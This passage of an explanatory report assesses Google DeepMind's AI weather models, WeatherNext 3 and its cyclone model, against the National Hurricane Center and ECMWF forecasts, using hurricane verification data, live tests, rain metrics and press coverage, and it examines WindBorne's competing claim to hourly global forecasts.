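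Google did less well on **intensity**, the storm's maximum sustained wind. In the Atlantic, its errors were within about one knot (1.85 km/h) of NHC's up to four days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, NHC did better than Google at every lead time, and at least one of the physics-based models that US agencies run specially for hurricanes also did better from 60 hours onward. At five days, the best of those models missed by 12 knots on average, NHC by 14.2 and Google by 16.7.

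The five-day comparison uses a small sample from one season, with 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many made only six hours apart for the same storm. Google's forecasts were also missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The opposite patterns in the two oceans may mostly reflect which storms happened to form. For example, NHC had unusually large track errors for Fernand, a storm that Google's model forecast well, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*.

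The forecasters could see Google's prediction while they wrote their own, so some of the official forecast's accuracy may come from that prediction.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, the most significant storm of 2025, struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots (about 295 km/h), tying the record for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by senior NHC forecaster Reinhart, gives preliminary figures of 93 deaths across the Caribbean and $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica.

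Melissa's track was difficult to predict because the steering winds were weak, the models' forecasts differed widely, and nobody knew how quickly the storm would develop. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, NHC predicted that it would reach western Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane, on a scale of five, with winds of 125 knots. A day later, its forecast of the storm's position four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles. NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

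According to Reinhart, Google's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to or slightly better than the official NHC forecast and considerably better than those of every other individual model. NHC's intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead.

Google DeepMind credits its model with predicting both the rapid strengthening and the landfall, and writes that this "enabled" NHC to issue its advance warning. There is good evidence that the model helped. Hogsett also recalls that the AI models settled very early on the likely track and intensity, and calls their guidance very valuable. But he describes it as a complement to the physics-based models, which he says did better in other cases. The forecasters predicted intensity more accurately than all the guidance, so they clearly did more than copy a prediction. No one can know how good their forecast would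 have been without Google's model.

### The cyclone study in *Nature*

Google published its research on the model in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, with contributions from NHC, CIRA and the Met Office. According to Google DeepMind, the goal of the study was to end a trade-off in hurricane forecasting between predicting a storm's path and predicting its strength. Global models have been best at predicting the path because large-scale winds steer the storm. Its strength depends on processes near its center that a coarse global grid can't resolve, so forecasters have used regional models with much finer grids to predict it.

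Google trained a single global model for both. It learned atmospheric motion from nearly 20 terabytes of global data and cyclone behavior from records of almost 5,000 past storms. Those records include each storm's maximum wind, so the model can predict it directly instead of reading it off a grid whose 28 km cells blur the narrow ring of strongest winds. This may partly explain why a coarse model can do so well, but Google DeepMind calls the full explanation an open question.

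The team tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, it predicted track, intensity and the extent of strong winds more than a day further ahead than earlier models could with the same accuracy. Its three-day forecast, for example, was as good as an earlier model's two-day forecast. Google DeepMind compares this gain to about ten years of normal progress.

NHC's figures for 2025 provide a check from a later season, using forecasts made in real time. In the Atlantic, Google's average track error at three days was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the 65.2 for ECMWF's main physics-based forecast at two days, a gain of almost exactly one day. In the eastern Pacific, the gain was about a day and a half. At five days in the Atlantic, however, the two models were equally accurate. The comparison is approximate because fewer storms last long enough to count at longer lead times.

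Forecasters already combine many models, and their forecasts are usually better than any single model's, so a gain of one day over another model doesn't give the public an extra day of warning. By the same calculation, Google's three-day track forecasts were about 9 hours ahead of NHC's official ones in the Atlantic and 15 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific.

John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who wrote NHC's verification report with two colleagues, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. So did Hogsett and James Franklin, a former NHC forecaster whose rankings the press often quotes. This overlap between the model's evaluators and its researchers probably makes little difference to the error figures, which come from a fixed calculation, but it matters more for judgments about how useful the model was.

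### The 2026 season

Google's model forecast storm tracks even better in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model, and its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than NHC's. On intensity, it was about level with the official forecast, and a method that combines several models did best.

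The older model probably accounts for most of this success. The figures end three days after Google announced WeatherNext 3, and in early August Google DeepMind said its work with NHC that year used an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts for each cyclone, up from 50 in 2025, whereas WeatherNext 3's ensemble has 64. The 1,000-forecast ensemble is meant to catch rare but dangerous outcomes, such as sudden strengthening like Melissa's.

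By 10 September, Weather Lab was showing cyclone tracks from WeatherNext 3, which Lowry calls experimental, so forecasters at NHC and elsewhere could look at them. It is unclear whether NHC has received them as regular guidance, because the label GDMI doesn't identify the model version.

The same uncertainty applies to the forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which made landfall near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Google's model was less accurate than NHC in forecasting the storm's strength. Meszaros refers only to Google DeepMind's model, and Google did not answer her questions.

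In Google's own tests, WeatherNext 3 had only slightly smaller track and intensity errors than WeatherNext 2, so NHC would have gained little by switching immediately. Switching mid-season would also have forced forecasters to learn a new model's tendencies while storms were approaching.

### How forecasters use the model

NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the center blends the best models because every storm presents different problems. Blending works best when the models' errors differ. If one model puts a landfall 60 km too far east and another puts it 40 km too far west, their average is off by only 10 km. Averaging helps much less if both models put the landfall too far east.

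Hogsett sees this as a main benefit of AI guidance, because AI models tend to make different errors from physics-based ones. A physics-based model can therefore improve the forecast even in a season when Google's model is more accurate.

NHC also uses computed blends of model forecasts. The simplest blends take the average of several models. A more elaborate one, HCCA, weights its component models by their past performance and is designed to correct their biases. In 2025, Google's single model forecast Atlantic storm tracks more accurately than HCCA up to four days ahead.

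Forecasters don't simply adopt the model with the best record, partly because a model with a low average error can still change its forecast sharply from one run to the next. Google's model had much smaller track errors than its nearest competitor or NHC for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026. But Lowry writes that the model's early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones did.

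Such jumps are a problem for officials, who can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again as a hurricane's predicted track shifts from a city to the open sea and back. NHC therefore changes its forecast gradually until it is confident that a shift is real, even though this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. That choice may explain part of Google's lead in the error tables.

### Why warnings stay with public agencies

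Google's model predicts a cyclone's position, strength and size, but people in the storm's path also need to know how high the sea will rise. Brennan describes using the forecast to predict such hazards as a central part of his forecasters' work. John Cangialosi told CNN (2025) that no AI model can predict a storm's track, strength and structure exactly, least of all its impacts.

A forecast of a hurricane's track leaves out much of the danger, as Melissa showed. Of the 93 people who died, 43 were in Haiti, although the hurricane's center came ashore only in Jamaica and Cuba.

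In the United States, NHC issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. Emergency managers plan around those messages, so a second set of warnings from a technology company could delay people deciding whether to leave. Google leaves official warnings to weather agencies, both on Weather Lab and in its data terms.

Hogsett firmly rejects the idea that AI will replace hurricane forecasters. He argues that as tools multiply, experts have to judge which to trust. He also says researchers are still working on ways to show forecasters why an AI model produced a particular result. The record so far supports his view, since NHC predicted intensity better than Google's model for both Melissa and Isaias, though an agency has an obvious interest in taking that position.

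### What WeatherNext 3 takes from public agencies

Google depends on public agencies more than they depend on Google. Besides the ECMWF analysis behind every run, nearly everything WeatherNext 3 learned came from data that governments paid to collect:

| Public source | What it supplies | When the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Analyses and short forecasts | Training and every run |
| US, European and Japanese weather satellites | Hourly images of clouds and water vapor | Training and every run |
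| NASA | IMERG rainfall estimates | Training |
| A radar satellite run by NASA and Japan's space agency | The measurements behind PARDIG | Training, through PARDIG |
| NOAA's collection of weather station data | Temperature and humidity near the ground | Training |
| IBTrACS, a NOAA archive of cyclone records | Position, strength and size of past storms | Training |

Google trains its models on a cyclone archive that includes the records National Hurricane Center specialists reconstruct after each season. Google's model now outperforms these forecasters at predicting cyclone tracks.

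Forecast models also rely on observations from aircraft. In September 2025, Hurricane Humberto and the developing storm Imelda were so close together that each could affect the other's path. To give the models more observations, NOAA sent a jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time. Google's cyclone model doesn't use aircraft data directly, but it presumably benefits when ECMWF includes the data in its analysis. If governments cut back on flights, satellites or weather stations, Google's forecasts would probably become less accurate, as would everyone else's.

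Several groups, including ECMWF itself, have built AI models that forecast from observations alone, an approach that might let Google do without ECMWF. Rasp and colleagues judge the results promising, but note that most such global models are not yet in operation or have a coarser resolution than conventional ones. Such a model would still need the observations.

ECMWF is also a competitor and gives its own AI forecasts to weather services. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), those forecasts were excellent on hurricane tracks in 2025 but had practically no skill on intensity.

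In August 2026, ECMWF presented a small model that corrects tropical cyclone intensity in its AI forecasts. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the model cut the intensity error on storms from 2025 to about a third. The remaining error of around 11 knots was statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model. The test used past storms, and Lowry notes that the correction so far covers only ECMWF's single AI forecast, not the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer. Still, the result suggests that Google's lead over ECMWF's AI on intensity could disappear quickly.

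Other agencies are also building their own models. NOAA has AI versions of its global forecasts, and the Met Office is developing an AI model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, according to the Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*. An agency that can run its own AI model has less reason to rely on a company that can change its terms or withdraw its data, though it may still want Google's forecasts as an additional source.

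### Companies

Google's product page for WeatherNext 3 lists no customers. The clearest named case from an earlier generation is Carrier, which Google Cloud (2025) presented in March 2025 as one of the first to adopt WeatherNext.

Carrier was developing a system that combines a home battery with heating and air conditioning and adjusts their use to the weather and the state of the power grid. With a good temperature forecast, the system could cool a house before a hot afternoon, when electricity is scarce, and save the battery for the evening. Google Cloud's announcement describes what the forecasts could add to the system but gives no results.

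Google has since retired the forecasts that Carrier adopted. Neither Google's product page nor the WeatherNext 3 paper mentions Carrier moving to a newer model.

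## How accurate the released forecasts have proved

In a live test in the summer of 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, by roughly 10% on average in the upper air during the first week of the forecast. Google ran that test itself, as it did almost every published test of the model. The largest gains Google advertises are for rain, and they shrink considerably when it scores the forecasts against instruments whose data were not used in training.

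### The live test

Rasp and colleagues scored the 00 and 12 UTC forecasts that WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS produced from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The test starts on 1 July because the production model's training data end the day before.

AIFS ENS was a strong baseline. ECMWF had upgraded it in May, along with its physics-based system. The new AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 3 had both been trained on some data from the upgraded physics-based system. WeatherNext 2 had not, which put it at a disadvantage. The live test is therefore a better guide to how WeatherNext 3 compares with AIFS ENS than to how much it improves on WeatherNext 2.

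WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than AIFS ENS for every upper-air variable. If AIFS ENS scores 1.0 °C for temperature, a 10% advantage means a score of 0.9 °C. Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% gain over WeatherNext 2 with about six hours of lead time. At that rate, 10% would be worth about half a day, though the conversion may differ for AIFS ENS.

The size of the ensembles explains almost none of this. The plain CRPS favors larger ensembles slightly, and WeatherNext 3 has 64 members against 51 for AIFS ENS. For a well-calibrated ensemble of *N* members, the expected score is higher than that of an infinitely large one by a factor of 1 + 1/*N*, so the difference here comes to

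$$\frac{1+1/51}{1+1/64}-1\approx 0.4\%$$

The choice of reference matters more. For the upper air, Rasp and colleagues scored each model against the version of ECMWF's analysis that the model starts from. Both versions come from the same raw data, but ECMWF converts the AIFS ENS version to that model's own grid before converting it to the 25 km grid used in the test. Rasp and colleagues found that this extra step meaningfully affects the scores.

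At the surface, WeatherNext 3 scored far better than AIFS ENS when both were compared with the analysis on WeatherNext 3's 10 km grid. This comparison put AIFS ENS at a disadvantage because its public forecasts are on a 25 km grid and the analysis didn't match the fields it started from. Scoring AIFS ENS against its own analysis at 25 km reduced its error substantially. WeatherNext 3 still did better on most surface variables and lead times, but by a smaller margin.

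Comparing forecasts with weather station measurements avoids the problem, because every model has the same target. At airport stations that Google had withheld from training, WeatherNext 3's station head had substantially smaller errors than AIFS ENS for temperature and relative humidity. WeatherNext 3's wind forecasts were about 5% better than the other models'. AIFS ENS was about as accurate as WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly less accurate on wind.

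The rain results also rest on independent measurements, because NASA had not yet published the final IMERG data for those weeks. Against ground radar in the United States, the PARDIG version of the rain forecast had the lowest error. Against rain gauges, the PARDIG and IMERG versions were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than AIFS ENS, which in turn did better than WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

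The test covers 84 starting times over six weeks, but these are far from 84 independent trials because forecasts that start 12 hours apart predict mostly the same weather. Six weeks is also too short to fit three 15-day periods that don't overlap. A single persistent high-pressure area over Europe could help or hurt one model for much of the test. Rasp and colleagues consider the main trends clear, but they warn against reading much into small differences and describe the rain scores as noisy.

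The test period was also summer in the Northern Hemisphere, so it included no northern winter storms. The test left out the interim runs too, so the evidence that hourly starts improve rain forecasts comes only from 2024.

### A full year of past weather

A test on the whole of 2024 makes up for the short live period. Rasp and colleagues used a version of WeatherNext 3 trained only on data up to the end of 2023, so its training data included none of the weather it had to predict. This version differs slightly from the model Google now runs, and ECMWF has since changed the analysis that the model starts from. But the test covers two runs a day through every season, so chance affects the result much less than in the live period.

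In the upper air, WeatherNext 3 beat WeatherNext 2 on most variables and lead times, typically by about 5% in the medium range. Near the surface, it did better on every variable the two models share and improved most on temperature.

Some of the surface gain comes from the finer grid alone. To score WeatherNext 2 on a 10 km grid, the team had to interpolate its 25 km values, which reduces accuracy. So they repeated the comparison using only the points the two grids share, one every half degree. WeatherNext 3's lead shrank but did not disappear. The interpolation had reduced WeatherNext 2's accuracy most for temperature and sea-level pressure in the first hours of the forecast.

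WeatherNext 3 scored substantially better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cloud cover, solar radiation and all the other variables that WeatherNext 2 lacks. These scores treat ECMWF's analysis as the truth despite its known biases, so a good score doesn't guarantee an equally good match to the actual weather.

#### Temperature at weather stations

The strongest evidence for WeatherNext 3 is its results at the roughly 250 airport stations that Google withheld from training. At short lead times, the station head's CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The improvement over ECMWF was similar for relative humidity.

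Rasp and colleagues corrected the other models' coarser forecasts for differences in elevation. A coarse grid cell often lies higher or lower than the station inside it, and air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometer of height, so a cell that is 200 m too high makes its forecast about 1.3 °C too cold. Even after this correction, the station head's uncorrected forecasts were much more accurate.

The competing forecasts in Google's test were corrected only for height, so they weren't the best that could be made from ECMWF's data. Weather services have used station readings to correct model output for decades. If a model is usually 2 °C too warm at a certain airport on clear winter nights, a statistical correction learned from past forecasts can remove most of that error. A power company that already adjusts ECMWF's forecasts to its own thermometers should therefore expect to gain less than 40%,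 and possibly much less.

The station head's real advantage may be that it needs no such history for a new site, at least where other stations are nearby.

The gain for wind was about 5% at early lead times. Wind readings are noisy, which raises every model's measured error and makes improvements harder to detect.

#### Tropical cyclones

WeatherNext 3 predicted the paths and strength of cyclones only slightly better than WeatherNext 2. The comparison covers storms in every ocean in 2024 and counts only cases that both models predicted. The gains are consistent, and larger for the extent of damaging winds one to three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 was already accurate, performing almost identically to the model that did so well in the 2025 hurricane season.

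The new model's ensemble is less satisfactory. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the members typically differ from their average by as much as that average differs from what actually happens. If the average forecast of a storm's maximum wind is typically off by 10 knots but the members usually lie within 6 knots of that average, the ensemble is too narrow, and forecasters who rely on it will be too confident.

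Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 generally has this fault for both intensity and the extent of strong winds, and has it more than WeatherNext 2 does. The spread in position was slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at short lead times and slightly better at long ones. They suspect that the larger network has memorized some of its cyclone training data, which contain only a few thousand storms.

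A narrow ensemble can have an accurate average and still underestimate the probability of unusual outcomes, such as a tropical storm that becomes a major hurricane within a day. Adding members from the same model would not correct this, because they would cluster just as tightly. On the published evidence, WeatherNext 3 is slightly better than its predecessor as a single forecast of a cyclone, but probably worse as a guide to how strong the storm might get.

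### What the rain percentages measure

Google uses four different percentages for the improvement in rain forecasts. They come from different comparisons:

| Improvement | Measured against | Rainfall total | Compared with | Is the measurement independent of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | IMERG, worldwide | 6 hours | WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | No |
| Up to 30% | Ground radar in the contiguous United States | 6 hours | The same two | Yes |
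| Up to 10% | Rain gauges | 24 hours | The same two | Yes |
| Up to 50%, for developers | IMERG, worldwide | Not specified | NWP | No |
| Up to 50%, for users of Google's products | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Unknown |

The first three are reductions in CRPS at early lead times, which Rasp and colleagues report for the PARDIG version of the forecast. "Up to" means they are the best results on each measure, and the gains are smaller at longer lead times.

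IMERG is an estimate with systematic errors, and scoring against it favors WeatherNext 3, which was trained on it. If IMERG usually records 3 mm in weather that brings 4 mm of rain, a model that has learned this error predicts 3 mm and gets a perfect score, while a model that correctly predicts 4 mm is marked 1 mm off. WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble were not trained on IMERG, so some of the 60% reflects WeatherNext 3 having learned IMERG's errors.

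The test is not independent, even though Google did not train the PARDIG version directly on IMERG. Both versions come from the same network, which learned from both data sets at once, and Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that IMERG could have influenced the PARDIG forecasts indirectly. The two data sets also draw on satellites from the same international program.

The IMERG version scores better when IMERG is the reference. In the independent tests, the PARDIG version scores better against American radar, and the two score about the same against daily gauge readings.

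The gauge test uses 24-hour totals, which don't penalize a forecast for predicting the right amount of rain at the wrong time of day. This probably reduces the measured advantage of a model that is good at timing, so the drop from 60% to 10% doesn't mean that five sixths of the improvement is illusory.

A gauge also measures rain at a single point, while the forecast covers a cell about 10 km across, and no global model can predict the differences within a cell. If such local differences account for 1.5 mm of a 2 mm total error, a model that halves the rest reduces the total to 1.75 mm, an improvement of only 12.5%.

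Still, people experience rain at a single point, which is also how a gauge measures it. Someone who wants to know how much rain will fall on their field tomorrow will probably notice a benefit closer to 10% than to 60%. The radar figure of 30% is a reasonable middle value for rain over an area, but it applies to the United States, one of the best-observed countries in the world.

**Light rain and heavy rain.** To find out where the improvement lies, the team also used the Brier score, which judges the forecast probability of exceeding a fixed amount:

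$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the rain exceeded the amount and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the rain exceeds the amount and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold gives the CRPS.

Rasp and colleagues tested rainfall thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm in six hours. WeatherNext 3 beat both rivals at all three, whether the forecasts were checked against IMERG, radar or gauges. The gains were largest near the boundary between rain and no rain, so the model is especially good at predicting whether it will rain at all.

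WeatherNext 3's probabilities are also more reliable. When a model gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble were overconfident, while WeatherNext 3 came closer to this ideal and stayed close throughout the 15-day forecast. However, this test used IMERG as the reference, which again gave WeatherNext 3 an advantage.

The highest rainfall threshold is 4 mm in six hours, a moderate amount, so these tests count 5 mm and 80 mm as the same event. The CRPS includes heavier rain, but such rain is so rare that ordinary days largely determine the average. Rasp and colleagues left extreme rain for future work because a single year contains too few cases for reliable scores. The 60%, 30% and 10% figures therefore don't measure how well WeatherNext 3 predicts the rain that causes floods.

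In its September announcement, Google wrote that people planning a day or more ahead would see "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" in its products. Google did not name the accuracy metric or the forecast it used for comparison.

Google gives the same figure with more detail on its developer pages. On the research and benchmarks page, it describes a reduction of up to 50% in Brier score and CRPS compared with NWP, measured against IMERG. On the benefits and limitations page, it repeats the figure and the comparison with NWP but doesn't mention IMERG.

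The promise to users most likely comes from this comparison. The 60% applies to early lead times, and the best result from a day ahead onward could well be nearer 50%. If the promise does come from this comparison, Google compared the raw output of WeatherNext 3 with a physics-based model, using a reference on which WeatherNext 3 had trained. Google Search users received neither forecast, because they moved from one blend to another. Google may also have an unpublished comparison of its products before and after the change, in which case the number could be the improvement in those products, as it appears to be.

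Even then, "50% more accurate" would mean that the score fell by half in the most favorable case, for example from a CRPS of 1 mm to 0.5 mm. It would not mean that the forecast is wrong half as often.

### Brightband's live ranking

Google bases its claim that WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global weather model to date on *Operational WeatherBench*, a public ranking of AI and physics-based models by an outside weather AI company, Brightband. Brightband updates the scores daily, using standard error measures and an open toolkit.

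According to Gear Live's *Google's WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026), Brightband scores the models against real observations as each forecast cycle completes. This has an advantage over tests on past years, because a company can't adjust its model to weather that hasn't happened yet or choose a favorable period afterwards. Gear Live checked Brightband's ranking on 4 September, the day after the announcement, and confirmed that WeatherNext 3 was the new leader.

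That supports Google's claim as of early September, but it doesn't establish which model leads in December because the ranking changes daily. Google also hasn't reported the size of the lead, which variables and lead times the ranking covers, or which rivals came closest. A model can rank first by a small margin, or by doing very well on temperature while another is better on wind.

Google released the data on 31 August and cited Brightband's evaluation on 3 September, but has not explained which forecasts the evaluation used. A ten-day forecast issued on the release date could not be scored until 10 September, so either Brightband must have had earlier forecasts or the first ranking covered only forecasts for a few days ahead. Any forecasts from before July may overlap with the model's training data. This uncertainty matters less by December, when more than three months of public forecasts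 are available to score.

WeatherNext 3 could also have a small advantage over rivals in rankings that use station readings, because most stations were in its training data. In Google's own test, having a station in the training data made a difference of only a few percent, so this would affect a ranking only when the scores were close.

### Other outside tests

Apart from Brightband's ranking, there is little independent evidence about WeatherNext 3's accuracy. *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026) describes another daily ranking, which the AI company VIDRAFT introduced in November. The ranking scores forecasts made one to seven days ahead for 24 cities on six continents, covering daily maximum and minimum temperature, maximum wind and total rain. It compares models only on days for which all of them supplied a forecast, so none can benefit from missing a difficult day.

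VIDRAFT's comparison has nine entries, including ECMWF's physics-based and AI models, American and German models, and VIDRAFT's own blend, but not WeatherNext 3. Adding WeatherNext 3 would help settle how its temperature forecasts compare with the others. The comparison would be less useful for rain, because VIDRAFT scores forecasts against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, whose rainfall has known biases.

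At least one of Google's rivals, the balloon and forecasting company WindBorne, also describes its own model as the most skillful global model to date. WindBorne's *What's New in WeatherMesh-6*, from June 2026, reports errors up to 38% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and up to 32% lower than those of ECMWF's AI ensemble. For temperature near the ground, WindBorne found its forecast for four and a half days ahead as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based forecast for one day ahead.

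WindBorne's 32% can't be compared directly with Google's 10%, because WindBorne gives its best result and Google gives an average. WindBorne also scored the mean of the ensemble from July 2025 to March 2026, before ECMWF upgraded its AI model, while Google scored the whole ensemble against the upgraded version. Rasp and colleagues cite WeatherMesh-6 but didn't test it. Either company could be right, and scoring both companies' forecasts on the same days would show which.

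Google leads in some outside comparisons of hurricane forecasts, but these don't isolate WeatherNext 3. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, of how AI models handled Hurricane Isaias in October. Google's model did best, but Lowry refers to it as Google DeepMind's model, a name that covers both WeatherNext 3 and the older cyclone model. The season's track scores that Lowry reported in September don't distinguish between the two either.

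### Record-breaking weather

Brightband's ranking measures everyday accuracy. According to Gear Live, Brightband tests extreme weather in a separate benchmark, but Google cites only the everyday ranking. Scores for extreme rain are also missing, so there is a gap in the evidence on extreme weather, when a wrong forecast does the most harm.

Research on older AI models gives some reason for concern about forecasts of extreme weather. According to Gear Live, a study in *Science Advances* led by Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared three AI models, including Google's GraphCast, with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. It used records set in 2020, including about 160,000 for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. A team at Rice University tested two other AI models on about 200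 tropical cyclones and found that the models predicted the storms' paths well but their strength and structure less reliably.

GraphCast made one forecast and learned to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely record-breaking. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 forecasts, which should help it predict records because a few of them can be extreme even when most are not.

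The problem's other cause remains because a model trained on past weather has no examples beyond the existing record at a given place, whereas the equations of physics also apply to new extremes. The narrow cyclone ensembles suggest that using 64 members doesn't automatically solve this. Scoring the 2026 forecasts on heat records alone would be a good first test, because temperature data are plentiful and reliable.

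### The forecasts in Google's products

No published test covers the forecasts that Search, Gemini, Maps and the Weather API have provided since Google added WeatherNext 3 to the blend. Google's comparison for the blended forecast ends in July 2025. Brightband scored the model's own output rather than the blend, as did Rasp and colleagues.

Good results for the raw model make better products likely, but the products could improve by more or less than the model did. Other models in the blend may already have corrected some of WeatherNext 2's errors, leaving less to gain. Google's further processing could also remove errors that remain in the raw data.

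An outsider could measure the change only with product forecasts saved before and after 3 September. Some months are easier to predict than others, so comparing August with October would not be enough. The fairest method would be to also save forecasts for the same towns from another weather service that kept the same model throughout, and see whether Google's lead over it grew.

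## How forecasters, competitors and the press responded

Most press coverage of WeatherNext 3 repeated Google's announcement, though a few outlets checked parts of it. Meteorologists outside Google have published little about the model. The claim most open to challenge is that WeatherNext 3 is the first global model to make a forecast every hour, because WindBorne, the balloon and forecasting company, announced hourly global forecasts three months earlier.

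### What the press added

On 3 September, Campbell (2026) summarized Google's post for the technology site Engadget in *Google's New AI Weather Model Uses Live Satellite Data For Higher-Resolution Forecasts*. 9to5Google also summarized the post, largely in Google's own words. The Verge named rain and snowfall as the main improvements, according to *Google says its AI weather model is getting better*, WorldPing's brief on The Verge's report. Google's list of variables doesn't include snow separately, so users of the raw data have to combine precipitation with temperature to estimate whether it will snow.

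Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) also follows the post closely, though Gizmodo did explain what Brightband's leaderboard is. It also asked Google for comment but got no immediate reply.

Gizmodo, 9to5Google and the advertising news site PPC Land (2026) also gave a misleading resolution for wind speed, 25 km, which PPC Land attributed to Google. That figure applies only to wind higher in the atmosphere. Wind at 10 m and 100 m, which matters to wind farms, is forecast on the 10 km grid. Gear Live reported this correctly.

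Published figures for the spacing of that grid also differed. Google usually gives 10 km. PPC Land noticed 11 km in one of the announcement's figures and wondered why. Info Data's *Come funziona WheatherNext 3 di Google?* (2026), an explainer from the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives 9 km. The actual spacing is 0.1 degrees, which is about 11 km from north to south. The east-west distance shrinks away from the equator, to just under 8 km at the latitude of Milan.

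PPC Land, more critical of the announcement than most, pointed out that Google left out the scores, margins and competing models from Brightband's ranking, the baselines and exact lead times for its rain figures, and the prices for the upgraded Weather API. Rasp and colleagues fill some of these gaps in the research paper, where they name the models they compared and show how the scores change with lead time. Google still hasn't explained the "up to 50%" it promised users of its own products.

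Hourly runs shorten the wait between forecasts to about an hour, but each forecast is already more than seven hours old when Google publishes it. PPC Land therefore overstated the forecasts' freshness when it wrote that hourly runs reduce a forecast's greatest age from nearly six hours to under one.

The same article considers advertising, a use that Google didn't promote. A digital billboard could switch from sunscreen to umbrellas when the forecast changes. PPC Land warns that better forecasts would make the success of such campaigns harder to judge, because the rain that triggers the umbrella advertisement also increases umbrella sales. An advertiser would need to leave some comparable billboards unchanged and compare sales near each group.

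Gear Live did the most checking. It confirmed Brightband's ranking and reported that the extra hourly runs cover only 48 hours, that Google hasn't released the model's weights, and that customers who want custom forecasts still have to use WeatherNext 2. It also argued that WeatherNext 3 has to be proven over a full season because older AI models have had trouble with extreme weather. That seems fair while scores for extreme weather are still missing.

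Ars Technica's *Update to Google's AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) drew on the research paper and identified the satellite input as the biggest change. It also noted that AI models need far less computing power than traditional ones, so forecasters can run them more often. Extra runs are of little use, though, without new observations such as the hourly satellite images.

Info Data compared Google's advice to consult official weather services with the small print under the Gemini chatbot, which says Gemini can make mistakes. The two notices are similar, but the weather notice also reflects the official services' responsibility for issuing warnings.

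### Was it the first global model to forecast every hour?

On its product page, Google DeepMind calls WeatherNext 3 the "first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day". In its launch post of 1 June 2026, three months before Google's announcement, WindBorne had already written that the global version of its AI model, WeatherMesh-6, "produces a fresh forecast every hour".

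The two systems compare as follows, with WindBorne's figures taken mainly from WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-6*, the model's documentation:

| | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherMesh-6, global version |
|---|---|---|
| New forecast | Every hour | Every hour |
| Reaches | 15 days in four runs a day, 48 hours in the rest | 15 days |
| Time between surface values | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Grid | 5, 10 or 25 km, depending on the variable | 25 km |
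| Ensemble members | 64 | 128 |
| Delay before users get it | A little over 7 hours | About 1 hour |
| Starts from | ECMWF's analysis or short forecast, plus satellite images | WindBorne's own AI analysis of observations |

WindBorne is faster mainly because it doesn't wait for ECMWF. Its AI system makes its own analysis from 11 types of observation, including readings from the company's balloons. A run at 00 UTC uses the observations available by then, and the forecast is ready 30 to 40 minutes later. Each hourly run from 01 to 05 UTC adds another hour of observations, and a new cycle begins at 06 UTC.

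WindBorne's newest observations are only about an hour more recent than Google's, a smaller gap than the difference in delay suggests. When WeatherNext 3's 09 UTC run reaches Cloud Storage at 16:10 UTC, its newest satellite image is from 14 UTC. By then, a WindBorne customer should have the 15 UTC run, with observations up to 15 UTC. But WindBorne's recent observations are more varied, while Google's come only from satellite images.

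WindBorne's documentation gives the initialization frequency as hourly, though WindBorne treats its six runs as updates within one cycle that starts at 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC. WeatherNext 3 also has a six-hour cycle, since its interim runs depend on ECMWF's latest analysis, so discounting WindBorne's runs on those grounds would also weaken Google's claim.

How well the claim holds up depends on what "first" refers to:

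| Possible meaning | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| First global model to make a new forecast every hour | No. WindBorne announced one in June 2026 |
| First to make a new 15-day forecast every hour | No. Most WeatherNext 3 runs stop at 48 hours, and WindBorne lists 15 days |
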